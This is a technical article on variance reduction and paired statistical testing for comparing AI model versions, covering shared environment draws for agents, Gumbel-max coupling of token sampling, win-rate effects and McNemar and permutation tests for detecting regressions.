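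The keys leave out free text, such as search queries and refund reasons. If they included it, an agent could avoid an outage by rephrasing its request. Random grading errors have a separate key for each episode.

Sakib went through three versions to arrive at these keys. The first tied each fault to the call's position in the episode, which recreates the problem in the back-office trace, and the environment's draws explained only 3% of the variance in reward. They later explained 33% to 38% before training, but Sakib had also changed the tasks and the types of fault, so the increase is not due to better keys alone.

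To define these percentages, Sakib calls one complete set of environment draws a schedule, ω, and writes ξ for the model's own sampling. The reward R depends on both, and its variance has two parts:

- σ²env = Var_ω(E_ξ[R | ω]) measures how much the expected reward varies from one schedule to another.
- σ²pol = E_ω(Var_ξ[R | ω]) measures how much the reward varies, on average, when the schedule stays the same and the model samples again.

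If half of all schedules are easy and half are hard, the baseline that succeeds 60% of the time might succeed with probability 0.9 on the easy ones and 0.3 on the hard ones. Both probabilities are 0.3 away from the average, so σ²env is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance within a schedule is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on easy schedules and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on hard ones, so σ²pol is their average, 0.15. σ²env and σ²pol sum to 0.24, the full variance of a pass-or-fail score with a success rate of 0.6.

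If two runs of this baseline have separate schedules, the variance of the difference between their rewards is 2(σ²env + σ²pol) = 0.48. If they share a schedule, both have the same expected reward, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Only the sampling noise of the two runs remains, and the variance falls to 2σ²pol = 0.30. (In the variance identity, the covariance of the two rewards equals σ²env, and the identity subtracts it twice.)

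For two different versions the cancellation is usually incomplete, because a schedule can lower one version's expected reward more than the other's. The variance of the difference is then the sum of the two versions' σ²pol plus the variance, across schedules, of the gap between their expected rewards. If the candidate succeeds with probability 0.9 on easy schedules and 0.5 on hard ones, its overall success rate is 0.7 and its σ²pol is 0.17. The gap is 0 on easy schedules and 0.2 on hard ones, so its variance is 0.01. The variance of the difference is therefore 0.15 + 0.17 + 0.01 = 0.33, compared with 0.45 for independent schedules.

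Sakib estimated the two parts from the eight runs of each task under each of eight schedules. The 64 rewards for each task form a grid with one row per schedule. The variance within each row, averaged over the rows, estimates σ²pol.

The variance of the eight row averages overestimates σ²env because each average of eight random runs also varies by chance. This adds σ²pol/8, which the evaluator must subtract. If the row averages have a variance of 0.11 and the average variance within rows is 0.16, the estimate of σ²env is 0.11 − 0.16/8 = 0.09. Sakib sets negative estimates to zero, which makes the estimate of the environment's share about 0.03 too high when the true share is zero.

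The part called σ²pol includes both the model's inconsistency and cases where a fault matters only if the model happens to choose a certain action.

Sakib then trained agents with shared schedules and with independent ones. Under tool faults, sharing raised the average final success rate from 61.8% to 66.8%, and the rate rose for all three training seeds, but sharing missed Sakib's preregistered target for faster learning. With random grading errors instead, the difference in learning was close to zero.

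### What counts as the same event

Giving the same event the same draw requires deciding which events count as the same. In an example from Buffalo and colleagues, an infectious nurse sees a patient at a clinic appointment in one run, and an equally infectious colleague fills in for that nurse in the other. If the key identifies the appointment, the patient gets the same infection draw in both runs, but if it identifies the patient and the nurse, the change of nurse produces a new draw.

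Either choice can be reasonable. The first assumes that the model already includes everything about the staff that affects the risk. The second allows for risk factors specific to each pair of people, but then the two runs have no matching event to compare. Buffalo and colleagues argue that the choice is a scientific assumption that software cannot settle automatically.

Similar choices arise with agents. Suppose the baseline refunds an order with a refund tool, while the candidate cancels the order with another tool that refunds it automatically. If both tools send the same request to the same payment service, it makes sense for them to share a draw. If they depend on separate services that fail independently, separate draws make more sense.

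The choice of keys doesn't affect either version's success rate, but it can change how many episodes the candidate loses and the baseline wins. An evaluator who reports a regression rate should therefore choose the keys before seeing the results and publish them with the rate.

Some events, such as the candidate's stock check, have no counterpart in the other episode under any sensible key. The baseline never uses the random number reserved for that check, so the check doesn't disturb the other draws, and the final results of the two episodes remain comparable. But we can't tell from these two runs whether the same check would have failed for the baseline.

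When most events occur in only one run, shared draws do little to correlate the results. The *Common Random Numbers* documentation for the simulation package CompetingClocks describes a way to detect this. The package records the random number generator's state for each named event and restores it when the event recurs in a later run. It also counts events that have no recorded state. A high count means sharing may not help, but the documentation recommends comparing the variance with and without sharing as the final test.

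### Matched draws, different histories

An event can have different consequences in the two runs even when it occurs in both with the same draw. One of Sakib's faults returns data from before the agent's latest change. This can mislead an agent that has just updated an address, while an agent that has changed nothing sees correct data. Rate limits also depend on what the agent did earlier.

Small differences can then grow. In Klein and colleagues' HIV model, continuing the programme did cause the few extra infections that remained in those simulated worlds, through chains of events. Similarly, in an agent evaluation, a harmless extra call may delay a refund until after another customer has taken the last replacement item. With matched draws, the evaluator can trace such a loss back to the candidate's action, but one such loss doesn't show that the action is a bad idea on average.

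Matching the environment also leaves the model's own sampling unmatched. In the example with easy and hard schedules, the candidate is at least as good as the baseline on every schedule. If the two versions share schedules but sample independently, the baseline wins and the candidate loses in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of easy episodes and 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of hard ones, or 12% overall, compared with 18% under fully independent draws. In an A/A comparison with shared schedules, the baseline would appear to regress against itself in 15% of pairs.

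This remaining noise can be large for robot policies. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) ran one policy three times per seed in a deterministic simulator. On 39% to 60% of seeds, depending on the setting, some runs succeeded and others failed. When the researchers also fixed the policy's sampling noise in one setting, all three runs had the same outcome on each of the 100 seeds tested.

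## Sharing token-sampling noise between language models

In the simulated back office, two runs with identical tool faults could still end differently because each model sampled its tokens independently. An evaluator who runs both models can also use the same sampling randomness for both.

### One random number for every token

A language model's vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens, and the sampler must pick one at random with exactly the probabilities that the model gives them. The Gumbel-max method does this in three steps:

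1. For each token, draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and convert it to g = −ln(−ln u). Numbers made this way follow the Gumbel distribution.
2. Add g to the natural logarithm of the token's probability.
3. Output the token with the largest sum.

To couple two models, the evaluator uses each token's g for both models. Suppose the text so far is "The meeting is on" and only three tokens can come next.

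| Token | Shared noise | Baseline probability | Baseline sum | Candidate probability | Candidate sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.2 | 0.5 | **−0.49** | 0.4 | −0.72 |
| Tuesday | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.70 | 0.4 | **−0.42** |
| Friday | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.51 | 0.2 | −1.51 |

The baseline outputs "Monday" and the candidate outputs "Tuesday". Since the noise was the same, the difference comes from the models' probabilities.

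The token with the largest sum is the one with the smallest value of −ln(u)/p, where p is the token's probability. This value behaves like the waiting time for a bus that arrives at random, on average p times a minute. If several such buses serve a stop, the chance that a particular one arrives first is its rate divided by the total rate. The token probabilities add up to 1, so each token is selected with its own probability p. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) includes a formal proof.

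How often will the two models agree? Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, derive an exact formula. If the models give token i the probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, both pick token j with probability

1 / Σᵢ max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ).

For "Monday", the three maxima are 1, 1 and 0.5, so both models pick it with probability 1/2.5 = 0.4. The whole joint distribution is:

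| | Candidate: Monday | Candidate: Tuesday | Candidate: Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: Monday | 40.0% | 8.2% | 1.8% |
| Baseline: Tuesday | 0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Baseline: Friday | 0% | 1.8% | 18.2% |

The models agree 88% of the time, compared with 36% under independent draws. The maximum for any coupling is 90%, but reaching it in general requires knowing both models' probabilities when sampling. Gumbel-max needs only one model's probabilities at a time, so a developer can store the baseline's answers, run a later candidate with the same seeds, and compare the two sets of answers.

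### What counterfactual stability rules out

The zeros in the table follow from a property called counterfactual stability, which means that the same noise can switch the output only to a token with a higher ratio of candidate probability to baseline probability. This ratio is 0.8 for "Monday", 1 for "Friday" and 1.33 for "Tuesday". "Monday" can therefore change to either of the other tokens, "Friday" can change only to "Tuesday", and "Tuesday" never changes. Gumbel-max has this property because, with the noise fixed, one token can overtake another only if its log-probability has risen relative to the other's.

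Oberst and Sontag introduced the idea in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) to identify which patients would have fared differently under another treatment policy. With only two outcomes, researchers often assume that a treatment that raises the chance of survival never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Counterfactual stability extends this assumption to more than two outcomes.

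Oberst and Sontag tested the method on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients. Standard estimates favoured a learned treatment policy that was worse than the existing one. The method identified the patients who had died but, according to the learned model of the disease, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, because the learned model did not include glucose.

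Oberst and Sontag had to assume counterfactual stability because data cannot show which random mechanism produced a patient's outcome. With language models, the evaluator chooses the mechanism. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) used Gumbel-max to generate alternative outputs from a single model, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues extended it to comparisons between models.

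Inverse-transform sampling, the language-model version of the inversion method used for queues, lacks this property. It divides a line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as the token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a single random number. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, outcomes A, B, C and D have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, which a new policy changes to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A draw of 0.4 gives B under the old policy and C under the new one, although B is as likely as before and C has become less likely. If D comes before C on the line, the same draw gives D under the new policy.

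In the weekday example, inverse-transform sampling makes the models agree 90% of the time, slightly more than Gumbel-max, but only 80% if the token order puts "Friday" between the other two. With a large vocabulary, a change in one token's probability can shift the intervals of thousands of others. Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect inverse-transform sampling to help when comparing similar models, but less than Gumbel-max does.

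Even with counterfactual stability, a candidate with a higher success rate can fail where the baseline succeeds. Suppose "Tuesday" is the correct answer and the candidate's probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Its success rate is 40%, up from the baseline's 30%, but the probability of "Friday" has grown by a larger factor. Under Daliri and colleagues' formula, the baseline succeeds and the candidate fails in 2.7% of pairs, compared with 18% under independent draws.

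### Savings on benchmarks

Corvelo Benz and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2026, prove three results about the variance of the difference between two models' scores. Their first proposition is the variance identity from earlier: sharing noise helps exactly when the scores have a positive covariance. They then prove that the covariance is positive in two cases:

- **Two possible answers.** Each answer is a single token and the sampler is counterfactually stable. This is the case, mentioned earlier, in which the better model never loses. (An evaluator who can see the token probabilities doesn't need to sample here, because the probabilities give the exact difference.)
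- **Many possible answers, one correct.** Each answer is a single token, the sampler uses Gumbel-max, and the models are similar enough. The proof shows that some sufficient degree of similarity exists, but not how much.

Daliri and colleagues' formula implies that the similarity condition is unnecessary. Let p and q be the two models' probabilities of the correct token. The maximum of two ratios is at most their sum, so both models succeed with probability at least pq/(p + q − pq). The denominator is less than 1 unless one of the models always succeeds, so this bound is higher than pq, the probability under independent draws. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.7, both models succeed at least about 48% of the time, compared with 42% under independent draws.

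This guarantee does not extend to longer answers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested three Llama models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and three quantised copies of the largest, which store its weights less precisely to save memory. Each model answered each question with ten seeds.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the models answered with a single letter. With shared noise, estimating the difference in accuracy between the 1B and 3B models on college computer science to within about 3.4 percentage points took 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models. If both models' scores have equal variance, these reductions correspond to correlations of 0.4 and 0.75 between the scores.

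On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on HumanEval, sharing noise helped in comparing similar models, such as the 8B model and its 8-bit copy, but made almost no difference for very different ones. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also compared eight Qwen models. Sharing saved at least 10% of samples for about 40% of pairs on college computer science, 61% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval.

These experiments provide little evidence about long chains of reasoning. The instructions for GSM8K specified a single number as the answer, so only HumanEval required longer answers. Evaluators also often run multiple-choice tests with greedy decoding, which leaves no sampling noise to remove.

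### Why long answers drift apart

The sampler uses new noise at each position in the text. Until the two answers first differ, both models are continuing the same text and their next-token probabilities may be close. After that, they are continuing different texts. If the candidate adds a token, each later token also moves one position along and is sampled with different noise from its counterpart in the other answer, much as the extra stock check shifted the later tool calls.

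Even small differences in token probabilities add up over a long text. Suppose two models choose between the same two words at every position, with probabilities that don't depend on the earlier words. The baseline picks each word with probability 0.5, while the candidate uses 0.51 and 0.49. With shared noise, they agree on 99% of tokens but produce the same 100-token text only 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100).

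Coupling whole answers could raise this to about 92%. The candidate gives slightly higher probabilities than the other model to some words in a long text and slightly lower probabilities to others. These differences largely cancel, so the two models give most complete texts similar probabilities.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, tested such a coupling:

1. Sample a complete answer from the baseline.
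2. Divide the candidate's probability of that answer by the baseline's. Use the same answer for the candidate with a probability equal to this ratio, or always if the ratio is above 1.
3. Otherwise, sample the candidate's answer from the part of its distribution that exceeds the baseline's.

Sharing noise does not change the candidate's probability of giving any particular answer. Zhang and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with three versions of it trained further with reinforcement learning. Each model answered each of 128 open-ended prompts 16 times, with up to 768 tokens per answer, and an AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 10.

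| | Independent draws | Shared token noise | Whole-answer coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error, relative to independent draws | 1 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.72–0.77 |
| Answers the judge had to score | 8,170 | 7,853 | 5,424 |
| Cost of generation and scoring | $2.29 | $2.24 | $2.02 |

Whole-answer coupling reduced the judge's scoring mainly because the models often gave identical answers, which need scoring only once. Skipping answers whose scores cancel when one model's score is subtracted from another's saved only about another 3%. Shared token noise produced few identical answers but still reduced the standard error enough to save roughly a quarter to a third of the runs, so answers with different wording can evidently have correlated scores. Whole-answer coupling would save 40% to 49% of the runs.

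Whole-answer coupling is harder to set up because it requires both models' probabilities for complete texts, and step 3 can take many attempts. Stored baseline answers are not enough, because the evaluator must also compute the baseline's probability for the candidate's new answers. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the costs with scoring at a quarter of its original price, shared token noise was the cheapest option.

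To compare more than two versions, *Fast A/B/n Testing* (2026) arranges them in a tree and couples each version as tightly as possible to its neighbours. Because a tree has no loops, all these pairwise couplings can always hold at once. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, this reduced the standard error to between 0.73 and 0.82 times its value under independent draws.

### Why win rates change and averages do not

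Open-ended chat questions often have no single correct answer, so evaluators ask a person or another model which of two answers is better. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. A tie counts as a win for neither model.

Coupling does not change the average difference between two scores, but it can change the win rate, because a win depends on which two answers are compared. In the earlier example with success rates of 0.6 and 0.7, the candidate leads by 10 points under every coupling, but its win rate varies.

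If each answer is either good or bad, a model's win rate is half the sum of its lead and the rate of disagreement. Of these two terms, sharing noise changes only the rate of disagreement. The candidate's win rate is (10 + 46)/2 = 28% under independent draws and (10 + 10)/2 = 10% under the coupling where the better system never loses.

Sharing token-sampling noise can change which model is ahead when three models are compared, but not when only two are. In an example from Corvelo Benz and colleagues, three models answer two equally common prompts, each of which has one good and one bad single-token answer.

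| Model | Success on prompt 1 | Success on prompt 2 | Average success | Win rate, independent draws | Win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 15.5% (third) | 5.3% (first) |
| B | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 15.7% (second) | 2.3% (third) |
| C | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 16.2% (first) | 3.0% (second) |

With independent draws, model A beats model B on prompt 1 with probability 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.208 and model C with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. On prompt 2, it beats them with probabilities 0.10 and 0.11. The average of the four is 0.1545. With shared noise, A never wins on prompt 1, where it is the weakest model, but its win probabilities on prompt 2 don't change, so the average falls to 0.0525.

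Under independent draws, prompt 1 produces many wins by luck because all three models succeed about half the time. Model C's result differs from its opponent's in 32.5% of comparisons, while model A's differs in 30.2%, and this gap outweighs A's slightly better average.

The reversal disappears if a tie counts as half a win. Model A then scores 50.4%, C 50.0% and B 49.6% under either method, which matches their ranking by average success.

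Corvelo Benz and colleagues looked for such effects in real models. The six Llama models answered 500 chat prompts with ten seeds each, and GPT-4o judged every pair of answers, with ties allowed. The margin of error for each win rate was at most 0.2 percentage points.

| Model | Win rate, independent draws | Rank | Win rate, shared noise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 38.6% | 1 | 36.7% | 1 |
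| 8B, 8-bit copy | 38.3% | 1 | 35.6% | 2 |
| 8B, 4-bit copy | 34.6% | 3 | 33.4% | 3 |
| 8B, 4-bit copy (AWQ method) | 33.1% | 4 | 31.6% | 4 |
| 3B | 28.3% | 5 | 27.9% | 5 |
| 1B | 16.6% | 6 | 16.5% | 6 |

Sharing noise separated the 8B model and its 8-bit copy, which had ranked joint first. It also produced more ties between similar models. The 8-bit copy's ties with the original rose by 24%, and its ties with the two 4-bit copies rose by 11% and 15%.

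Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that rankings with shared noise may be more intuitive. Their Llama results fit this, since a compressed copy would not normally beat its original, but their results for other families do not. With shared noise, Mistral version 0.3 fell from joint second to fourth, below both of its compressed copies, and a 7B Qwen model fell below the 8-bit copy it had tied with. Ties may partly explain this. If an original resembles each copy more closely than the copies resemble each other, shared noise gives it the most ties, which add nothing to its score.

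### Are ordinary rankings confounded by luck?

With enough data, the ordinary win rate between two models converges to a real quantity, the probability that a random answer from one beats a random answer from the other. Corvelo Benz and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a model's apparent advantage in ordinary rankings may not be genuine but "confounded by the randomness inherent to the generation process". A confounder must be linked both to which model answers and to how good the answer is, and independent draws have no link to the choice of model.

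It also matches what users see. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, each model samples independently. Someone who asks the old version a question today and the new version tomorrow also gets independent samples.

But most users see one answer at a time and care about how good it is likely to be. In the three-model example, they would do best with model A, which the ordinary ranking puts last. That ranking is misleading because it leaves out ties. Counting each tie as half a win corrects it without shared noise.

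That correction is not always enough when answers have more than two levels of quality. Suppose two models each give answers A, B and C equally often, and a judge prefers B to A and C to both. A coupling could pair the first model's A, B and C with the second model's B, C and A. The second model then wins two comparisons out of three, though the models are identical. In a similar example from Zhang and colleagues, the judge's preferences run in a circle, with A beating C, and the second model wins every time. Reversing the pairing makes the first model win every time. (Shared Gumbel noise would not cause this particular problem, since identical models would always tie.)

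An evaluator who has numerical scores can avoid the issue by ranking models on their averages. If only pairwise judgements are available, independent draws are better for predicting which model users will prefer side by side, while shared noise is more useful for studying how a change to the model altered its answers. Either way, a report should give wins, ties and losses separately and state how the draws were coupled. The coupling matters even more for claims that an update harmed particular users. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested only win rates, so the effect on other ranking methods, such as the Elo ratings used in chess, remains open.

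### Vocabularies, access and seeds

Models need a shared vocabulary to share noise, because each random number is assigned to a token. Successive versions of one model often have the same vocabulary, and small differences are easy to handle. Version 0.3 of the Mistral model has 768 more tokens than its predecessors, so Corvelo Benz and colleagues used the larger vocabulary for all versions and gave the extra tokens a probability of zero in the older ones.

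Models from different developers may split text into different tokens. In principle, an evaluator could convert two such models into models that predict one character at a time, then share noise between the converted models. But the conversion relies on approximations and might change which model performs better.

The evaluator also needs the next-token probabilities or control of the sampler. A developer has both for its own models, including private ones, but an outside evaluator may receive only finished text.

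With open models, running both with the same seed can be enough to share the noise, because the software may already use a form of Gumbel-max. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, uses one in its standard sampler. vLLM, a program for running language models, also uses one for requests with a seed, according to *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026). Rounding differences on a server can still change a token when two sums are almost equal.

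The evaluator should use a different seed for each prompt. Ali had Qwen 2.5 answer multiple-choice questions in 100 passes, with the same seed for every question in a pass. Noise that made the letter B more likely on one question then made it more likely on all of them. The variance between passes in the shares of A, B, C and D answers was 11.8 times what chance would produce, compared with 1.03 times when each answer had its own seed.

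The total number of correct answers did not vary unusually, because gains on questions where B was correct offset losses elsewhere. An evaluator who looked only at total scores would have missed the problem. On a benchmark where most correct answers were B, the totals would have become noisier. The evaluator can avoid this problem by computing each seed from the prompt's ID and the repetition number, leaving out the model's name so that both versions get the same seed.

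## Statistical tests for two models run on the same prompts

After running both versions on the same prompts, an evaluator has two scores per prompt and wants to know whether the candidate's average is really lower or only looks lower by chance. Much current practice goes back to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The benchmark average is an estimate of the average over the whole pool, which is what the evaluator wants to know.

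### The standard error of a paired difference

Let dᵢ be the candidate's score minus the baseline's on prompt i, and let d̄ be the average of these differences over n prompts. Miller estimates the standard error of d̄ as

SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ).

The range d̄ ± 1.96 × SE is then a 95% confidence interval for the true difference. Here are invented results for 100 prompts:

| | Candidate succeeds | Candidate fails |
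|---|---|---|
| Baseline succeeds | 60 | 9 (regressions) |
| Baseline fails | 2 (improvements) | 29 |

Accuracy falls from 69% to 62%. The difference dᵢ is −1 on nine prompts, +1 on two and 0 on the rest, which gives a standard error of 3.3 points. The interval for the drop runs from 0.6 to 13.4 points. Ignoring the pairing would give a standard error of 6.7 points and an interval from a gain of about 6 points to a loss of about 20.

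### Tossing a coin for each disagreement

The normal approximation behind that interval is rough with only 11 disagreements. The exact version of McNemar's test avoids the approximation. If the two versions have the same overall success rate, a prompt on which they disagree is equally likely to be a regression or an improvement. The one-sided p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of getting at least as many regressions among the 11 disagreements as the evaluator observed.

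In this example, the p-value is the probability of at least nine heads in 11 tosses of a fair coin. Of the 2¹¹ = 2,048 equally likely sequences, 55 have nine heads, 11 have ten and one has eleven, so the p-value is 67/2,048 = 0.033. This is below the usual threshold of 5%, so the evaluator would conclude that the candidate is worse. Kübler and colleagues recommend the one-sided test for detecting deterioration. A two-sided test, which can also detect improvement, would double the p-value to 0.065, above the threshold, so the evaluator should choose between the two tests before seeing the results.

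In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) simulated five tests for paired yes-or-no results on 500 prompts. All had false-positive rates close to 5%, but the exact test typically detected a real difference 76% of the time, compared with 79% for the standard approximate version of McNemar's test.

The test ignores prompts on which the versions agree, so adding 9,900 prompts that both answer correctly would leave the p-value at 0.033 but shrink the drop in accuracy from 7 percentage points to 0.07. A small p-value is therefore evidence that accuracy dropped, but not that the drop is large.

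Disagreements that cancel out make a drop harder to detect. At a 5% significance threshold, the one-sided test needs about 6.2 × f/δ² prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size δ, where f is the share of prompts on which the models disagree. Detecting a 1-point drop takes about 1,200 prompts if the models disagree on 2% of them, and about 6,200 if they disagree on 10%.

(Miller's planning example needs a correction. For two models with evenly spread scores and a correlation of 0.5, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. The variance of the difference under those assumptions is 1/12, not the 1/9 in the example, so about 730 questions are enough.)

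### Eight-bit models and plain reruns

Kübler and colleagues tested altered versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on six benchmarks with 25,282 examples in total. They began with four changes that should not affect the answers: repeating the same run, using different software, using one GPU instead of eight, and using another type of GPU. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of scores still flipped because of rounding errors. Improvements and regressions were close to balanced, and none of the tests indicated a drop.

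They then tested quantised versions, including one that used 8-bit precision for the cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for the text so far.

| Version | Regressions | Improvements | Share flipped | Change in accuracy | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
| 8-bit weights (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
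| 8-bit cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | −1.73 points | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

The two 8-bit versions flipped almost the same share of scores, but only the one with the 8-bit cache had a detectable drop in accuracy. About half of its net loss came from a single maths benchmark. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, but treating the two runs as independent samples would have raised it to about 0.44, and a two-sided test would then not have detected the drop.

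Kübler and colleagues compared their test with two rules of thumb from earlier work. One flags a model when its accuracy drops by more than 2 points, and the other when at least 5% of examples flip. The first rule missed the damage from the 8-bit cache, while the second flagged the version with 8-bit weights, whose average accuracy did not fall. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the 8-bit cache lowered accuracy by 0.29 points, which the test detected (p = 0.025) and both rules missed.

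Prompts on which the two models agree carry no information about the difference between them, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing prompts that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times, with some randomness, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and removed the questions it always or never got right. This cut the benchmark almost in half but kept 1,662 of the 1,864 flips that the 8-bit cache had caused.

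This saves money when a team tests many compressed copies of one model, but it is risky for a more general update. The clearest kind of regression is a question that the baseline always gets right and the candidate gets wrong, and this method removes such questions before testing the candidate on them.

### Combining several benchmarks

A team that runs six benchmarks needs to turn six sets of flips into one decision. Kübler and colleagues propose three methods:

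- **Pooled test.** Add up the regressions and improvements from all benchmarks and run McNemar's test once. This works best when the candidate gets slightly worse everywhere.
- **Max-drop test.** Divide the net number of regressions on each benchmark by the square root of its number of flips, and take the largest result. Then simulate how large that maximum would be by chance. This works best when only one benchmark is affected.
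- **Fisher's method.** Calculate a p-value for each of the T benchmarks, add up their logarithms and multiply by −2. If nothing got worse, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom. In simulations, this was a compromise between the other two.

The methods can give different results. One quantised version, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, had 577 regressions and 549 improvements overall, for a pooled p-value of 0.21. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it had 17 regressions and only 4 improvements. The max-drop test gave a p-value of 0.014, and Fisher's method gave 0.013.

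Kübler and colleagues count a drop as significant if any of the three p-values is below 5%, and this version meets that criterion. The criterion is lenient, since its false alarm rate could in theory reach 15%, although the rate was lower in their simulations. They also tested several other versions, which made it more likely that at least one would meet the criterion by chance. Results on new science questions would be a better basis for rejecting the model than another analysis of the same 21 flips.

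### Graded scores, repeated runs and related prompts

McNemar's test needs pass-or-fail scores. For graded scores, an evaluator can use a permutation test:

1. Calculate the average difference between the two versions.
2. Reverse the sign of each prompt's difference with probability one half, as if the two versions had swapped scores, and calculate the average again.
3. Repeat step 2 m times and count the number of times, k, that the result is at least as bad for the candidate as the real one. The p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1).

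Reducing graded scores to pass or fail discards information. Kübler and colleagues compared the original Llama model with its 4-bit version on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored each answer by how closely it matched a correct one, and the average fell from 59.2% to 55.3%. The permutation test gave a p-value of 0.00001 on the graded scores, but 0.042 after they converted scores above 50% to passes and the rest to failures.

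The permutation test also works with several runs per prompt, provided the evaluator first averages the runs on each prompt. Suppose an evaluator runs the 100-prompt comparison ten times with greedy decoding and gets identical answers each time. The extra runs add no information, but counting every run separately turns 9 regressions and 2 improvements into 90 and 20, and lowers the p-value from 0.033 to less than one in a billion.

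The paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the difference between the two models' average scores. The evaluator draws n prompts at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, keeps each prompt's two scores together, and calculates the difference in averages. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for a simple average over many prompts, where the standard error gives much the same answer more quickly. The bootstrap is more useful for complicated measures, such as a ratio of two averages. Wang shows that for pass-or-fail scores and many questions, the bootstrap, the paired standard error and the coin-toss calculation agree closely.

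All of these methods, in their basic form, assume that prompts are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or translating one problem into several languages. If the candidate misreads a passage, it may lose every question about it. The clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

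SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over groups of (Σ within the group of (dᵢ − d̄))² ).

Miller measured how much clustering changes the standard errors of single models' scores. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, a set of maths problems in several languages, but only 1.1 times as large on another reading benchmark. Evaluators who use the bootstrap can account for clustering by resampling whole groups. For example, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) asks each question in several paraphrases and resamples questions with all their paraphrases.

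### More questions or more answers?

Wang divides the variance of the difference between models A and B into two parts:

Var(A − B) = Varₓ(E_ε[A − B]) + Eₓ(Var_ε[A − B]).

The first term is data noise, from the choice of questions x, and the second is prediction noise, from the seeds ε. Averaging K answers per question divides the second term by K and leaves the first unchanged. With independent seeds, pairing reduces only the first term. The two methods therefore work well together, as Wang's estimates for typical models on HumanEval illustrate:

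| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

In Wang's data from many benchmarks, prediction noise in paired comparisons was usually larger than data noise, so sampling more answers to the same questions can greatly reduce the total noise. One example compares two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The second run scored higher throughout training, but every score comes from the same 500 problems, so a plot of the scores isn't enough to show that the second run would also do better on other problems.

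An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference between the runs. A paired analysis gave a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7, for a two-sided p-value of about 0.09. When Wang averaged the results on each problem over five consecutive saved versions of each model, the z-score rose to 3.5 and the p-value fell to about 0.0005. The averaged comparison is between two stretches of training, so a developer who wants to release one particular version should instead sample that version several times.

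An evaluator who cares only about the exact prompts in the test can ignore data noise. Wang gives the example of a driving test whose questions are all public. Data noise matters for most benchmarks because they stand in for questions that users have not asked yet.

Miller advises against using greedy decoding to remove prediction noise unless the developer will also deploy the model that way. Suppose a model's success probabilities on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Greedy decoding turns each probability into 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions.

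A higher average can also be the wrong goal. In an example from Wang, one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, 50% against 10%. But if a program can check the answers, as in formal proofs, the first model can solve every problem through repeated attempts, while the second still solves only half.

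### Leaderboard gaps, many comparisons and repeated looks

Kotawala applied paired tests to public leaderboards, calling a gap between two models resolved if the benchmark has enough questions to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time at the 5% level. This requires a gap of at least 2.8 standard errors. Statistical significance requires only 1.96, so gaps between 1.96 and 2.8 standard errors are significant but unresolved.

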